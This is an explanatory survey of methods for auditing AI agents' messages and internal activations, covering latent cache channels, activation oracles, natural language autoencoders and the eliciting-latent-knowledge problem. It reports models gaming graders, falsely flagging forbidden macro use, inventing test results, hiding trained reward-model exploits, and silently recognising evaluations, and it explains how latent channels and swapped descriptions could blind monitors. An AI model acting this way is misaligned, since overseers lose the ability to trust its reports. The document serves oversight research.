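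The method also needs people to do the same task as the machines, which would be difficult if the task involved two agents exchanging thousands of messages about a company's network. And it chooses from phrases people have already used, so it will return the nearest one even when none fits.

### Translating with no shared task

Researchers who study sperm whales have even less to work with, because they cannot watch people do what whales do. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask when translation is possible from recordings alone. Their method compares many candidate translators and keeps the one whose output across all the recordings is the most plausible English.

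They illustrate the idea with three Welsh sentences: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". Suppose a reader with no Welsh knows that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, and salmon eat herring. "Bwytaodd" is in every sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" appears twice in one sentence, which fits sharks eating sharks. "Eog" must then mean "salmon", and "bennog" must mean "herring".

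The puzzle has a solution because "siarc" has to mean the same thing each time. A translator that could invent a new meaning for every sentence would always produce plausible English and tell the reader nothing. In one of their models, Goldwasser and colleagues show that the error rate is, apart from constant factors, at most

log n / (α²d) + (1/α) √(r log n / m)

where n is the number of things the human language can name, r is the number that the unknown language names, d is the average number of facts that connect each thing to others, α is the share of common ground between the two languages, from 0 to 1, and m is the number of recorded sentences. Recording more sentences shrinks the second term but not the first. If the common ground halves, it takes four times as many connections to keep the first term the same. A richer language is therefore easier to translate, because a wrong guess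 about one word soon makes other sentences absurd.

By this standard, the depot's code is hopeless. It has four unconnected letters, and if each bay is free equally often, all 24 possible dictionaries remain equally plausible however many messages the auditor records. The auditor could identify the right one only by watching where the lorries go. Kottur's serial numbers are also a bad case, because no part of a number means the same thing from one object to the next.

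The method assumes that the true translation is never ruled out as implausible. This creates a further danger for auditors that whale researchers may not face. Suppose two pricing agents collude, and one tells the other to raise its price on Friday. A translator that treats honest messages as much more likely than collusion might render this as "prices usually rise on Fridays". The less an auditor expects wrongdoing, the more evidence such a translator would need to report it.

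Goldwasser and colleagues' results are proofs and small simulations, and they do not show that anyone could find the best translator in a reasonable time. *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (2025) applies the same general approach to codes that trained agents developed. Goldwasser and colleagues think millions of fluent and consistent translations would be a good sign that a translator works, but they describe two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. An auditor has a great advantage over someone listening to whales because the auditor can change a message and send it again.

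### Language-model agents that stop exchanging text

Overseers may still be able to read messages that sound strange to people. In a video that spread online in February 2025, two AI agents on the phone about a hotel booking discover that they are both AIs and switch from English to rapid beeps. Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built the demonstration, called GibberLink, at a hackathon. The beeps carried ordinary text encoded with ggwave, a public program that turns characters into tones and back again, so anyone with a recording and the program could read every word.

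Other systems communicate without text. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a method that pauses one model halfway through its layers, combines its activation with one from another model, and then lets it continue. The paper reports an improvement of up to 27 per cent over messages in English, using less than a quarter of the computation.

More recent systems mostly pass on the key-value cache. This cache holds numbers that a language model computes for each token at each layer and reuses when it processes later tokens. A second model that receives the cache can continue much as if it had processed the text itself.

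*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses a small trained network to convert one model's cache into a form that a different model can use. Accuracy was about 3 to 5 per cent higher than with text messages, and the exchange was 2.5 times as fast on average. With one pair of small models, a text exchange took 1.6 seconds, mostly for the first model to write the message, and a cache exchange took under half a second. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) uses a much smaller converter that passes on only what the other model does not already have. This exchange was 8.5 times as fast as text.

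*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduces LatentMAS, which goes furthest in replacing written messages between agents. A planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence. Each of the first three reasons by feeding its last activation back in as its next input, without choosing a word, and then passes its cache to the next agent. Only the solver produces text. Zou and colleagues report accuracy up to 14.6 per cent higher than the alternatives they tested, with answers about four times as fast.

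*Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) reports that agents in every deployed system of this kind still exchange natural language. It also cites a controlled study by Wenzel in which caches and similar channels matched text but never beat it.

If developers do switch, overseers will lose both the ability to read messages as agents send them and a record to examine later. The survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) notes that the text agents exchange also serves as an audit log and a place to look for faults. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR's investigators could work from the agents' message board. If those agents had passed caches to one another instead, the investigators would have found files of numbers that could be used only with the right version of the right model.

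### Whether the receiver uses the message

A message may contain information that its receiver ignores. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, therefore distinguish between the information someone can decode from a message and the information that changes the receiver's behaviour. An auditor who finds a customer's address in a cache has shown that the address was there, but not that it affected what the receiver did.

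In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) swapped the caches in LatentMAS to find out what the receiver uses. In one test, only the sender saw a list of made-up facts that the receiver needed for its answer. In another, the sender and receiver could both see an ordinary medical exam question. Both tests had four possible answers.

| Cache the receiver got | Needed the sender's facts | Medical exam |
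|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 100% | 75.2% |
| One from a different question | 11% | 74.8% |
| One with irrelevant facts in the same format | 24% | not tested |
| All zeros | 2% | 60.5% |

When the receiver needed the facts, the cache delivered them perfectly. With a cache from the wrong question, the receiver did worse than guessing because it often gave the answer that the wrong cache supported. On the medical exam, a cache from another question worked as well as the correct one. Replacing the correct cache with zeros lowered the score by nearly 15 points, so the receiver benefited from having a normal cache but hardly at all from its specific contents.

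Cheng and colleagues found similar results on school mathematics and science questions with models from the same family. The benefit of the correct cache was smaller than the 2.8-point advantage over text that LatentMAS reports. Zhang and Emu's results were less clear-cut. With one small model on school mathematics, a cache from another question lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, and the correct content recovered 5.2 of them. They used only 100 questions, compared with 500 in each of Cheng and colleagues' runs. Still, both studies show that an accuracy score alone cannot establish what a message contributed.

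Other systems behaved differently. Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of the sender's private facts in the version of Cache-to-Cache that Fu and colleagues released. A third system, KVComm, which passes on the cache from about a third of the layers, got 32 per cent right with the correct cache and 23 per cent with the wrong one.

The same channel carried private facts without error when the receiver had a use for them, so the medical exam result does not show that the channel is harmless. When the receiver can do a task alone, a test on that task gives auditors little evidence of what the agents could tell each other on other tasks.

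### What an auditor can do about it

The simplest policy is to require text. If Wenzel's result holds up, this takes more time and computation but loses little or no accuracy. *Draft-KV* (2026) suggests a possible compromise, since its training includes rebuilding text from the messages before models use them for a task. Operators would need to test the rebuilt text like any other translation. Ordinary text can also drift or carry hidden signals, but an operator can test it by rewording it. Rewording a cache is harder when nobody knows which changes would preserve its meaning.

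If a company insists on passing caches, it can log them. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording each message alongside the action that followed it, then replacing or blocking the message to see whether the action changes. Storage is an obstacle. In Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, the cache takes up about 147 kilobytes per token, so a 2,000-token message takes up nearly 300 megabytes, compared with about 8 kilobytes for the same number of tokens in plain text. In LatentMAS, the sender computes the same cache each time it gets the same input, so the company could store the input instead and recompute the cache on request, but only as long as it keeps the exact model and settings.

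Translation is most promising when the agents' job involves few possible situations, as with the hospital robots. The auditor can then run the sender in every situation and measure the mismatch for each phrase. For broader jobs, the auditor should test a translation on new messages, as with a glossary, and report how well it predicts the receiver's next action.

An auditor can also test whether a particular fact influences a decision without translating the agents' messages. Suppose an insurer has one agent read claims and pass its cache to a second agent, which sees nothing else and decides which claims to investigate for fraud. Neither agent is allowed to consider the claimant's birthplace. The auditor changes the birthplace in 200 files, has the first agent read them again, and gives the new caches to the second. The decision changes in 34 cases, compared with 5 when the auditor reruns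 the original files. Information about birthplace is therefore very probably reaching the second agent through the cache.

This is strong evidence of an influence that the auditor already suspected. If the first agent also passes on whether the claimant has a lawyer, the birthplace test will miss it. To find influences that nobody thought to test, the auditor would need a way to read the numbers.

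## Translating internal states into English

Researchers have developed three main kinds of activation reader, which turn a model's internal numbers (its activations) into text. The logit lens decodes an activation as if the model were about to write its next token. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about activations. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in English and is rewarded in training when a second model can rebuild the activation from that description.

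### The logit lens

To choose its next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It computes each score by multiplying the activation from its last layer, position by position, with a fixed list of numbers for that token and adding up the products. A standard formula then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same steps to an activation from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between.

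Suppose a model is giving clues in a guessing game, and one of its middle layers produces the activation (2, 1). If its vocabulary had only three words, the calculation might look like this:

| Word | The word's list | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| tree | (1, 1) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 | 67% |
| cloud | (1, 0) | 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 | 24% |
| gold | (0, 1) | 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | 9% |

The logit lens applies a model's final scoring step to its middle layers. It can rank "tree" first even if the model is only writing "It has leaves". The lens takes little compute and needs no training. But it produces only a ranking of single tokens, so it can't show whether the model is about to write "tree" or is avoiding the word. Middle layers may also store information in a form that doesn't suit the final scoring step, so a variant called the tuned lens adds a small trained correction for each layer.

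### Activation oracles

Researchers can train a model to translate activations into whole sentences. The training requires examples with correct answers, which are hard to get when nobody knows what an activation means. In 2024, Pan and colleagues got around this problem with a method called LatentQA. They gave a model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recorded its activations during a conversation. They then trained a second model to answer questions about the first model from those activations, using the instruction as the source of correct answers.

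Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended LatentQA to a wider range of questions. They trained each oracle on about a million examples of three kinds.

| Training task | Where the activations come from | What the oracle has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A conversation with an assistant that has a set personality or constraint | "What is the assistant's tone?" |
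| Classification | A text with a known property, such as a film review | "Is this sentiment positive?" |
| Context prediction | A run of 1 to 20 tokens from any text | Which tokens came just before or after? |

Context prediction needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like. The tokens to predict never overlap with the ones the activations came from.

The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer, a question mark as a placeholder for each activation, and the question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation to the oracle's own numbers at its placeholder:

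h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's list of numbers at the placeholder, v is the activation under study, and the bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. If h is (6, 8) and v is (0, 2), their lengths are 10 and 2, so the formula scales v up to (0, 10) and adds it to h, giving (6, 18). This rescaling lets one oracle read activations of very different sizes. Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's numbers instead of adding to them, but Karvonen and colleagues found that replacement made the activations grow too large during training.

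An auditor can ask a trained oracle any question but must word it carefully. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes how to ask an oracle whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in deployment. The researchers take activations at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the model, and compare the oracle's scores for the words "evaluation" and "deployment". They ask the question with the words in both orders, in case the oracle tends to give the last one a higher score.

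### Natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained activation readers without writing any questions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that start as copies of the monitored model. The describing model receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a few short passages about it. The rebuilding model is trained to reproduce the activation from those passages alone.

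The rebuilding model is cut off at the layer the original activation came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt and produces its own activation at the last token. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, this activation is the state of a model that has just read a description, not the state to be reproduced. A final trained step therefore multiplies and shifts its numbers to reconstruct the original activation.

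Suppose the original activation is (3, 4) and the rebuilt one is (4, 3). Both have length 5. The cosine measures how closely they point in the same direction, and subtracting it from 1 gives the mismatch:

1 − cos(rebuilt, original) = 1 − (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 1 − 0.96 = 0.04

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train with a loss equal to the squared distance between the two activations after scaling each to length 1. A perfect match would give 0. Here the scaled activations are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so the loss is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. For activations of length 1, the loss is always twice the mismatch, so reducing one reduces the other.

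A loss of 0.08 is hard to interpret alone, because activations from one layer may all be fairly similar. Researchers therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with that of always guessing the average activation:

FVE = 1 − average loss / average loss when guessing the mean

If the NLA's average loss is 0.08 and guessing the mean gives 0.40, the FVE is 1 − 0.08 / 0.40 = 0.8. An FVE of 0 means the NLA does no better than guessing the mean, and 1 is a perfect score. The Claude NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, but a high FVE does not show that every sentence in a description is true.

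Training has two stages. The first, called the warm start, is needed because a fresh copy of the model has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense when it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list what a language model would be using at each point to predict what comes next. The describing model learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the rebuilding model learned to produce the activations from the summaries. By the end of this stage, the FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4. The summaries were Opus's guesses at what a model would be processing, and the team acknowledges that they introduced unknown biases.

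The second stage is reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the describing model writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the rebuilding model turns each into numbers. Suppose "a complaint about a house" leads to a loss of 0.30 and "a tenant's second complaint about a leak" to a loss of 0.12. The second description earns more reward, so the describing model becomes more likely to write similar descriptions. Meanwhile, the rebuilding model learns to produce numbers closer to the original ones.

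The loss does not require the descriptions to be in English. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far in style kept the descriptions readable.

### Testing oracles on planted secrets

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets, so they could check every answer the oracles gave. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B each hinted at a secret word without writing it. Some other versions answered as if the user were a man and others as if the user were a woman, but all of these denied knowing the user's gender. A version of Llama-3.3-70B followed instructions written in a code and never revealed them.

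The oracle had trained only on the original models. It named the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading internals, based on the logit lens. For the coded instructions, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent. The earlier methods took up to four steps that researchers had tuned by hand, while the oracle needed one question, which Karvonen and colleagues chose from two they had written for each task. However, on one of the three tasks, the oracle did worse than writing "The secret is..." and letting the model finish the sentence, which doesn't use activations.

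Oracles can also help show how retraining has changed a model. Karvonen and colleagues trained six models to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. They ran each original and its retrained copy on the same harmless prompt, gave the oracle the difference between the two sets of activations, and asked it to describe what was happening in the text. An auditing agent, a model that carries out an investigation, used the answers to guess what the retraining had done. It scored 2 out of 5 on average, which means it could identify the subject of the bad advice but could not tell that something was wrong with the model. An earlier method got the same score, but researchers had to tune it on about 100 outputs for each task.

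An oracle can fail to find knowledge that a model clearly has. Karvonen and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. When asked for facts such as the person's favourite food, the oracle was right about 14 per cent of the time for the open models and 35 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The open models got more than 80 per cent right when asked directly.

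In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the method by using text the monitored model had written, activations from more layers, and a better way of inserting those activations. The oracles became much more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable.

NLAs can also reveal secret words without anyone asking about a secret. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on 12 models, each hiding the word "moon", "ship" or "snow", using describing models trained on the original versions. Depending on the model, the descriptions contained the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of the positions they read. At the lower rate, an auditor who read 20 descriptions would see the word about three times, but would still have to notice that it mattered. These figures cannot be compared directly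 with the oracle's 21 per cent because the models and scoring differed.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

When Anthropic tests whether Claude will do something harmful, good behaviour is less reassuring if Claude has recognised the test. Claude sometimes writes that it suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without saying so in writing.

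Anthropic's researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, produced an English description of the model's internal state at each token, and had another model look for references to an evaluation. They counted a response as showing signs of awareness that it was part of a test if any of its 50 descriptions contained such a reference. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97 per cent. Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16 per cent of responses in a test of destructive coding, where the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The share was 26 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, and under 1 per cent in ordinary conversations whose users had agreed to the use of their data. Across 16 evaluations, the share was above 5 per cent in ten, and in seven of those the model's responses never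 mentioned a test.

The percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers read. If each description had an independent 0.35 per cent chance of mentioning an evaluation, they would find at least one mention in 16 per cent of responses after reading 50 tokens in each, and in half after reading 200. So the 16 per cent figure is not the model's estimate of the chance that it is being tested.

Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested, so the researchers changed things that should affect that belief and checked whether the descriptions of its internal states changed too. They first compared tests with real use. The method flagged two of 50 internal coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers then rewrote 11 evaluations to seem more realistic. Signs that the model was aware of being tested fell or stayed the same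 in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

The researchers also used steering, adding a list of numbers to a model's activations while it runs. They built the list by subtracting activations for a prompt about an ordinary conversation from activations for a prompt about a test. Adding the list increased the signs of awareness in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced them. This is the least independent of the checks, because the researchers changed the same numbers that the describing model then read.

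Given these results, the NLA is useful for comparisons, such as checking whether a rewritten test is more convincing than the original. It can still miss suspicions that the model writes down. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 the chance to blackmail an engineer, the model's text mentioned being tested more often than the NLA's descriptions did. The 50 tokens rarely fell on the relevant passage, and even descriptions from tokens next to it showed no sign of suspicion.

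Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test would be simpler, but the question might prompt it to put together clues it had missed before, and the overseer would have to trust it to answer honestly.

### Investigating a deliberately misaligned model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an NLA helps with a complete investigation. They used it on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to be misaligned. The researchers had given Haiku documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 flaws in reward models, which often score a language model's answers during training. The flaws included scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advised seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained Haiku to exploit 47 of the flaws and hide that it was doing so.

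An auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could talk to the model being audited and use various tools. It succeeded if it found out that this model knew its odd habits exploited flaws in reward models. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other tools for reading the model's internals. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found that the NLA's descriptions linked this habit to known biases in reward models.

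The researchers knew which reports were correct because they had planted the motive, but an auditor of an ordinary model would not know. If ten agents each had an independent 13 per cent chance of success, there would be about a 75 per cent chance that at least one succeeded, but the auditor would still have to work out which of the ten reports to believe.

The advantage depended on whether agents could search the documents from the model's first stage of training. Those that could found the Oxford study without much trouble, and the NLA didn't help them. The NLA also didn't help agents find significantly more of the odd habits, but it did help them connect a habit to its cause. The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model revealed the link to reward models. Others trained two-thirds of the way through did not, although their output often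 mentioned particular habits.

### Findings from audits of Claude

Anthropic has used NLAs in several audits of Claude models before release. The evidence for what the descriptions suggested varies.

| What the model did | What the descriptions suggested | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 answered a message in English with Russian | It was treating the user as a Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian | Researchers found training examples with questions translated into English and answers left in the original language |
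| Opus 4.6 answered 491 after a rigged tool returned 492 | It had already worked out 491 and relied on that | Attribution graphs, which estimate how internal features affect an output, gave a similar account |
| Opus 4.6 ended a rhyming couplet with "rabbit" | It had planned the rhyme by the end of the first line | Editing the plan changed the rhyme about half the time |
| Claude Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro, then set a flag claiming it had not | The flag was there to mislead a grader | The transcript contains the macro and the flag, but not the motive |
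| An early Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that its game strategy had won in test runs | It was inventing the results | The session had no tool for running code |

The first case is the most convincing, because the descriptions led researchers to a fault they could then find in the training data. They would also have struggled to think of the right question for an oracle in advance.

To edit the plan for the rhyme, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and also changed related words such as "carrot". They rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, subtracted the original activation from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's activation at the end of the line. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The added numbers might have made words like "mouse" more likely regardless of what the model had planned.

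A second experiment avoids that problem. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line of code in its instructions gave a reward for even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't mention an odd number, so it seems to have changed something the model used to choose its answer. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

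In May 2026, Anthropic used an NLA to survey the training of Claude Opus 4.8 on a much larger scale. It sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and produced descriptions for 50 tokens in each. In around 5 per cent of episodes, the descriptions referred to a grader that did not appear in the prompt or the model's text. In 0.5 per cent, the model appeared to be trying to exploit the grader, though some of these episodes had prompts that mentioned grading. Anthropic has some confidence, based on earlier experiments, that the NLA was not just inventing these references, but it does not trust the exact rates.

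In September, Anthropic gave an NLA to a Claude-based investigator and had it look for differences between Claude Mythos 5.1's text and its internal states. Other monitoring had already flagged most of the transcripts, so the findings cannot show how common any behaviour is. In one transcript, the model spent many simulated months giving a dependent user good advice. The NLA's descriptions included "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated", although nobody had mentioned an evaluation. Much later, the model's own reasoning briefly considered whether the conversation was a roleplay or a test, which partly supports the translation. Anthropic did not think any of the patterns it found were signs of significant misalignment.

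For the invented game results, the independent evidence is the missing tool, which proves that the model had run no tests but not that it represented its report as false. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) studied such cases more systematically in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave Qwen3-8B 62 clerical tasks that it could not complete because information was missing, and kept the cases in which it reliably made up a value without admitting it. The descriptions sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". On transcripts with nothing made up, the same method raised a false alarm only about 1 per cent of the time.

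Bazzani and Mossing also found that descriptions can contain knowledge that a model cannot easily report. They asked Qwen to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English, the age group of bloggers, and the period in which books were written. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen did better with an NLA's descriptions of its activations than with the text itself.

### Choosing a method

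An auditor who already knows what to look for has cheaper options than an NLA.

| Method | Does the auditor need to know what to ask? | Can it surface the unexpected? | Output for each activation | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes, and needs labelled examples | No | One score | Activations |
| Logit lens | No | Only as single tokens | A ranking of the vocabulary | Activations and the model's list for each token |
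| Activation oracle | Usually | Sometimes, with an open question | An answer, often short | Activations and, in the standard method, the model's weights |
| NLA | No | Yes | Around 500 tokens | Activations and, in the standard method, the model's weights |

Probes, the logit lens and written descriptions need very different amounts of computation. For a model with eight billion weights, activations of 4,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a probe needs 4,000 multiplications per activation and the logit lens needs 600 million. A language model does very roughly one multiplication per weight for each token, so a 500-token description from a model of the same size takes about four trillion. That is 500 times as many as the monitored model needed to process the token that produced the activation.

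Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require writing five million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider NLAs impractical for much longer transcripts. Describing only 50 of the tokens would require writing 25,000, but could miss the important passage. A sensible compromise is to run a probe or a text monitor on everything and use the NLA where it flags something odd.

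Training an NLA also takes a lot of computing. Karvonen and colleagues trained an oracle for the 8-billion-weight Qwen model in 10 hours on one H100, a chip widely used for AI, and one for the 70-billion-weight Llama model in 90 hours on the newer H200. Reinforcement learning for an NLA on Gemma-3-27B used 16 H100s for a day and a half, or 576 chip-hours, not counting the warm start.

There are ways to save money. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs seem to work on retrained versions of the same model, though they did not study this closely. A smaller reader may also be enough. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-weight model, trained with a different method, read larger models' activations better than readers built from those models did. Bazzani and Mossing averaged the activations of up to 256 neighbouring tokens and described the average. Averaging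 made invented facts easier to detect, until the averaged span grew longer than the invented passage, but it made secret words harder to find because they showed up mainly at the start of a reply.

Oracles and NLAs also differ in the evidence they provide. If an auditor asks an oracle whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may guess yes because the question suggests it. A reference to Russian in an NLA's description is stronger evidence, since nobody asked about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple changes in wording moved their own oracles' scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction. But an NLA may leave out the subject the auditor cares about.

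Denamganaï compared the NLA with the oracle on the same activations, asking the oracle one general question. Monitors had to pick the true account of what the model was doing from several candidates, and they did somewhat better with the NLA's descriptions than with the oracle's answers. The descriptions and answers shared only a minority of their concepts, so one cannot simply replace the other.

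All of these methods need activations, which companies do not normally provide through their public interfaces. Anthropic has released its training code and trained NLAs for several open models, so anyone can study those. An outside auditor of a closed model has to ask the developer for the weights, recorded activations or finished descriptions. An auditor who receives only descriptions cannot choose which tokens to read, and cannot edit a description to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

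## Testing whether a translation can be trusted

An auditor must still decide whether to believe an English description of a model's internal state. If the description mentions Korean history, the auditor can check it against the text the model was reading. But the most useful descriptions are about things the text does not show, such as what the model expects or intends, and the auditor has nothing to compare those with. Researchers were working on this problem before today's activation readers existed.

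### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Most of the sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the video. In one sequence, a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond.

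To predict that video correctly, the AI must have calculated that the camera would show a false picture, so people would like to ask it whether the diamond is still there. They add a second part to the AI, the reporter, which answers questions using the AI's internal calculations. They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in cases they cannot judge.

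Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One is a direct translator, which converts what the AI has worked out into human terms. For example, the AI might track what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" or "abroad". The direct translator looks up the diamond's position and chooses the phrase that fits. The other is a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

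When people judge a case correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answer, so the training data cannot distinguish them. They differ when the video falsely shows that the diamond is safe, because the human simulator then reports that it is safe. Suppose people label 1,000 training cases and a trick fools them in five. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 995, so training favours the wrong reporter.

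More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to depend on them, because a sufficiently capable AI might find plans that fool every camera. In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year, but in 2026 Denamganaï still treats the problem as unsolved. Denamganaï also warns that researchers who label a statement about an activation as true or false have usually assumed the problem away.

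Activation readers could go wrong in the same way as the reporter. An activation oracle learns from questions with known answers, and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts from another model's guesses about what a text would bring to mind. Either could learn to give the account that a sensible person would expect from reading the text. Denamganaï cites evidence of this from Li and colleagues, who found that the transcript alone is enough to solve existing tests of activation readers. They also found that the readers' reports often reflect their own knowledge instead of the monitored model's.

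### Why a good reconstruction proves little

Developers usually judge an NLA by how well its second model rebuilds an activation from the first model's description. Denamganaï proves that no such score can certify that a person will understand the description correctly.

Suppose a council uses a model to sort building applications, and an NLA describes the model's activations with phrases such as "about to approve" and "about to refuse". Someone alters the NLA so that the describing model writes "refuse" wherever it would have written "approve", and the reverse. They also alter the rebuilding model so that it swaps the two words back before it starts. It then works from exactly the same text as before and produces the same numbers. If D is the describing model, R the rebuilding model, s the swap and h the activation,

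R(s⁻¹(s(D(h)))) = R(D(h))

If the original NLA explained 80 per cent of the variance, so does the altered one. But an overseer who reads the altered descriptions will be wrong about every decision. The same argument applies to any consistent swap of one text for another. The philosopher W. V. Quine made a related claim about human languages, that rival translations can fit all the evidence.

The proof does not show that real NLAs swap meanings. Their training starts from ordinary English, and Denamganaï accepts that good reconstruction and accurate descriptions may often occur together in practice. But experiments show that an NLA can reconstruct well while describing inaccurately. In one that Denamganaï cites, Zhang and Turner started an NLA from deliberately implausible summaries. After training, it explained 68 per cent of the variance, compared with 70 per cent for a normal NLA. A judging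 model rated 0.7 per cent of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6 per cent for the normal NLA. Reinforcement learning had lowered the normal NLA's figure from 21 per cent.

Bazzani and Mossing saw something similar in 12 training runs. Scores on every test of usefulness improved early on. Later, reconstruction kept improving, but the NLAs got worse at revealing how a model had solved a mathematics problem and when a book was written.

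An NLA can also raise its score by copying the text. When Bazzani and Mossing gave an NLA activations from 12 neighbouring tokens, its descriptions copied an average of 11 tokens in a row from the text, compared with about 3 for the standard version. This NLA explained about 80 per cent of the variance, but a rebuilding model that read only the last 12 tokens of the text reached 64 per cent. Most of the 80 per cent can therefore be achieved without describing what the model was thinking. In their other tests, Bazzani and Mossing found no sign that the copying had done serious harm so far.

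Rewording the descriptions is a partial check for private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and reconstruction got only slightly worse each time. That is good evidence against a code that depends on exact wording. But rewording would not expose the council's altered NLA if both halves had learned to treat "refuse", "turn down" and the French "refuser" as signs of approval.

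### Telling a true account from a near miss

To test a translation, Denamganaï proposes showing a reader a description of an activation and several short accounts of the conversation the activation came from. The reader then has to use the description to pick out the true account.

The test is harder when the false accounts are closer to the true one. Suppose the true account is "the user asks for a vegetarian lasagne recipe for six people". In an identification test, the false accounts describe different conversations, perhaps about a tax form or a broken printer, and the word "cooking" would be enough to choose correctly. In a discrimination test, the false accounts differ only in a small detail, such as "the user asks for a vegan lasagne recipe for six people". Overseers usually need the discrimination test. For example, they may already know that an agent was working on the company's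 backups, and want to know whether it was restoring them or deleting them.

NLA training does not directly reward discrimination, because it is a generative game, in which the listener never has to choose between similar items.

A near miss is an edited copy of the true account, and editing leaves traces. A reader might pick the right one because it sounds more natural. To measure how much the candidates give away by themselves, Denamganaï runs each test again with a description from a different conversation. The score on this second run is the shuffled-evidence floor, and the gain is

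gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

Suppose a reader has to choose between four accounts. They choose correctly 25 per cent of the time with the wrong description and 40 per cent of the time with the correct one. The gain is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20, which means the correct description provides a fifth of the improvement needed to reach a perfect score.

Denamganaï scores readers by the share of false accounts they rank below the true one, so guessing would give 0.5. The measured floors, which are readers' scores with descriptions of the wrong conversations, ran from 0.32 to 0.70, so a raw score can be misleading. One reader scored 0.72 on a set of near misses, but its floor was 0.70.

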